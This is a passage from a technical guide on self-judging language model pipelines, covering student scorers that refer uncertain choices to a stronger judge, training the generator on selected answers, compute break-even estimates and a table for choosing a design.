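| About 10%, at random | 87.5% | 70.0% |
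| About 10%, the most uncertain | 89.2% | 71.6% |
| About 43%, the most uncertain | 91.6% | 81.9% |
| All | 92.3% | 88.1% |

Referring 9 per cent of the RewardBench pairs produced almost two fifths of the possible gain and took 245 seconds instead of 1,113. On RM-Bench, where the small model was much weaker, referring 11 per cent produced less than a fifth of the possible gain. The small model was also wrong on many RM-Bench pairs that it did not flag.

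Xu and colleagues referred pairs to the stronger judge based on how far they lay from the small model's training data, not simply because the two scores were close. They reasoned that a stronger judge can help with unfamiliar texts but not with pairs on which people themselves disagree. This matters for self-judgement because drafts from one generator are usually close, and the judge may be nearly as unsure about them as the small model.

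Suppose a program makes 1,000 choices between two drafts and refers to the judge the 100 where the student's scores are closest. The judge disagrees with the student on 40 of them. If the judge is right in 24 of those cases and the student in 16, the referrals produce a net gain of 8 correct choices, or 0.8 percentage points. If the judge is right in 36, the gain is 3.2 points. A developer can estimate how often the judge is right by labelling a few hundred such disagreements.

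The computation is easier to predict. In the 400-token case, using a student with its own cache takes 4.6 times as much computation as a plain answer. Judging every segment with cached text adds another 24 times, while referring only 10 per cent of segments to the judge adds 2.4, for a total of 7.0 instead of 28. If the judge sees only the two leading candidates, the total falls to 5.8.

### Training the generator on the selected answers

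A developer can also run the search on many questions, then train the generator either to imitate the winning answers or to prefer them to the losing ones. This puts the gain from the search into the generator's weights, so afterwards it writes one draft per answer and needs no scorer.

Zhang, Hong and Yu trained both the reward channel and, using DPO, the generator on the best and worst of five answers to each prompt, so the two methods can be compared directly. Against the original model's greedy answers, the trained generator's greedy answers won 82.6 per cent of the time, search with frozen weights won 79.7 per cent, and the two combined won 89.4 per cent. Adding search to the DPO model beat that model's own greedy answers 74.3 per cent of the time, so search still helped after training. The labels came from an outside reward model, but Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding training has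 the same form and uses the model's own scores.

This method takes the least computation per answer when the standard is fixed and there are many answers, but it has several drawbacks. As with a student, a developer can no longer change the standard by editing a prompt. If the judge favoured a fault, the generator will have learned it, and the developer has to retrain the generator. Answers also come without scores, so the program can't use one to decide when to try again or ask a person. The gain may not extend to kinds of questions that were missing from the training set.

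The risk grows if the newly trained model judges the next round of answers. Keeping a copy of the original model as the judge avoids most of the decline that Zhu and colleagues measured. The developer can also use this copy to check samples of the new model's answers.

### When a separate student pays for itself

In the 400-token case without caching, the judge reads an average of 575 tokens in each of two calls, so labelling one text takes 1,150 tokens and labelling 100,000 takes 115 million. A student one eighth the size of the generator saves about 36,700 tokens per answer, so it has to replace the judge for roughly 3,100 answers to save as many tokens as the labelling used. The 100,000 texts come from about the same number of answers, since each answer yields 32 candidates.

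Training adds to this. The texts average 425 tokens, and a training pass takes about three times as much computation as reading them. For a student of this size, one pass over 100,000 texts takes about as much computation as the generator uses to process 16 million tokens.

| How the judge would otherwise work | Labelling | Training | Saved per answer | Answers to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
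| Every segment, no cache | 115 million | 16 million | 36,700 | 3,600 |
| Every segment, cached text | 30 million | 16 million | 9,400 | 4,900 |
| Best of 4 whole answers, cached text | 30 million | 23 million | 1,000 | about 54,000 |

These figures exclude the tokens used to write the drafts, which add 5 million in the first two rows if no user receives the answers. They also apply only if the first student is good enough. With cached text, each further training run adds about 1,700 answers to the break-even point.

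Changing the standard matters much more. The program will usually have discarded the cached vectors for old drafts, so rescoring 100,000 stored texts takes about 115 million tokens, and retraining brings the total to 131 million. Compared with a judge that uses cached text, the new student saves that many tokens only after the service has written about 14,000 answers. A service that writes 5,000 answers a month and revises its standard every month would do better to keep the judge.

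A small scorer on hidden states removes most of the training computation but still needs the labels. If it needs as many labels as the student, its break-even point with cached text is therefore about 3,100 answers. It may need fewer labels, since Guo and colleagues used 48,000 labelled answers.

### Choosing among the designs

The break-even point only shows which design uses less computation. When errors have serious consequences, a small scorer trained to copy the generator's judgement should not make the final decision, because it repeats the mistakes that the generator and the judge share. A test, a stronger judge or a person should decide instead, and the scorer can at most reduce the number of drafts that need checking. The volumes below assume answers of about 400 tokens.

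| Volume of use | Changes to the standard | Cost of an error | Access to the generator | Design to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a few thousand answers | Any | Low or moderate | Text only | Judge prompt on the best of 4 whole answers |
| Tens of thousands | Every few weeks | Low or moderate | Text only | The same, stopping early when a draft scores well |
| Tens of thousands, scored by segment | Every few months or less | Moderate | Text only | Separate student that refers doubtful choices to the judge |
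| Tens of thousands or more | Every few months or less | Low | Hidden states | Small scorer on hidden states |
| Hundreds of thousands, with an answer key for training | Rarely | Moderate | Can train the weights | Last-token score, combined with voting |
| Millions | Rarely | Low | Can train the weights | Training on selected answers, with the original model as a check |
| Any | Any | High | Any | Tests, a stronger judge or a person for the final decision |
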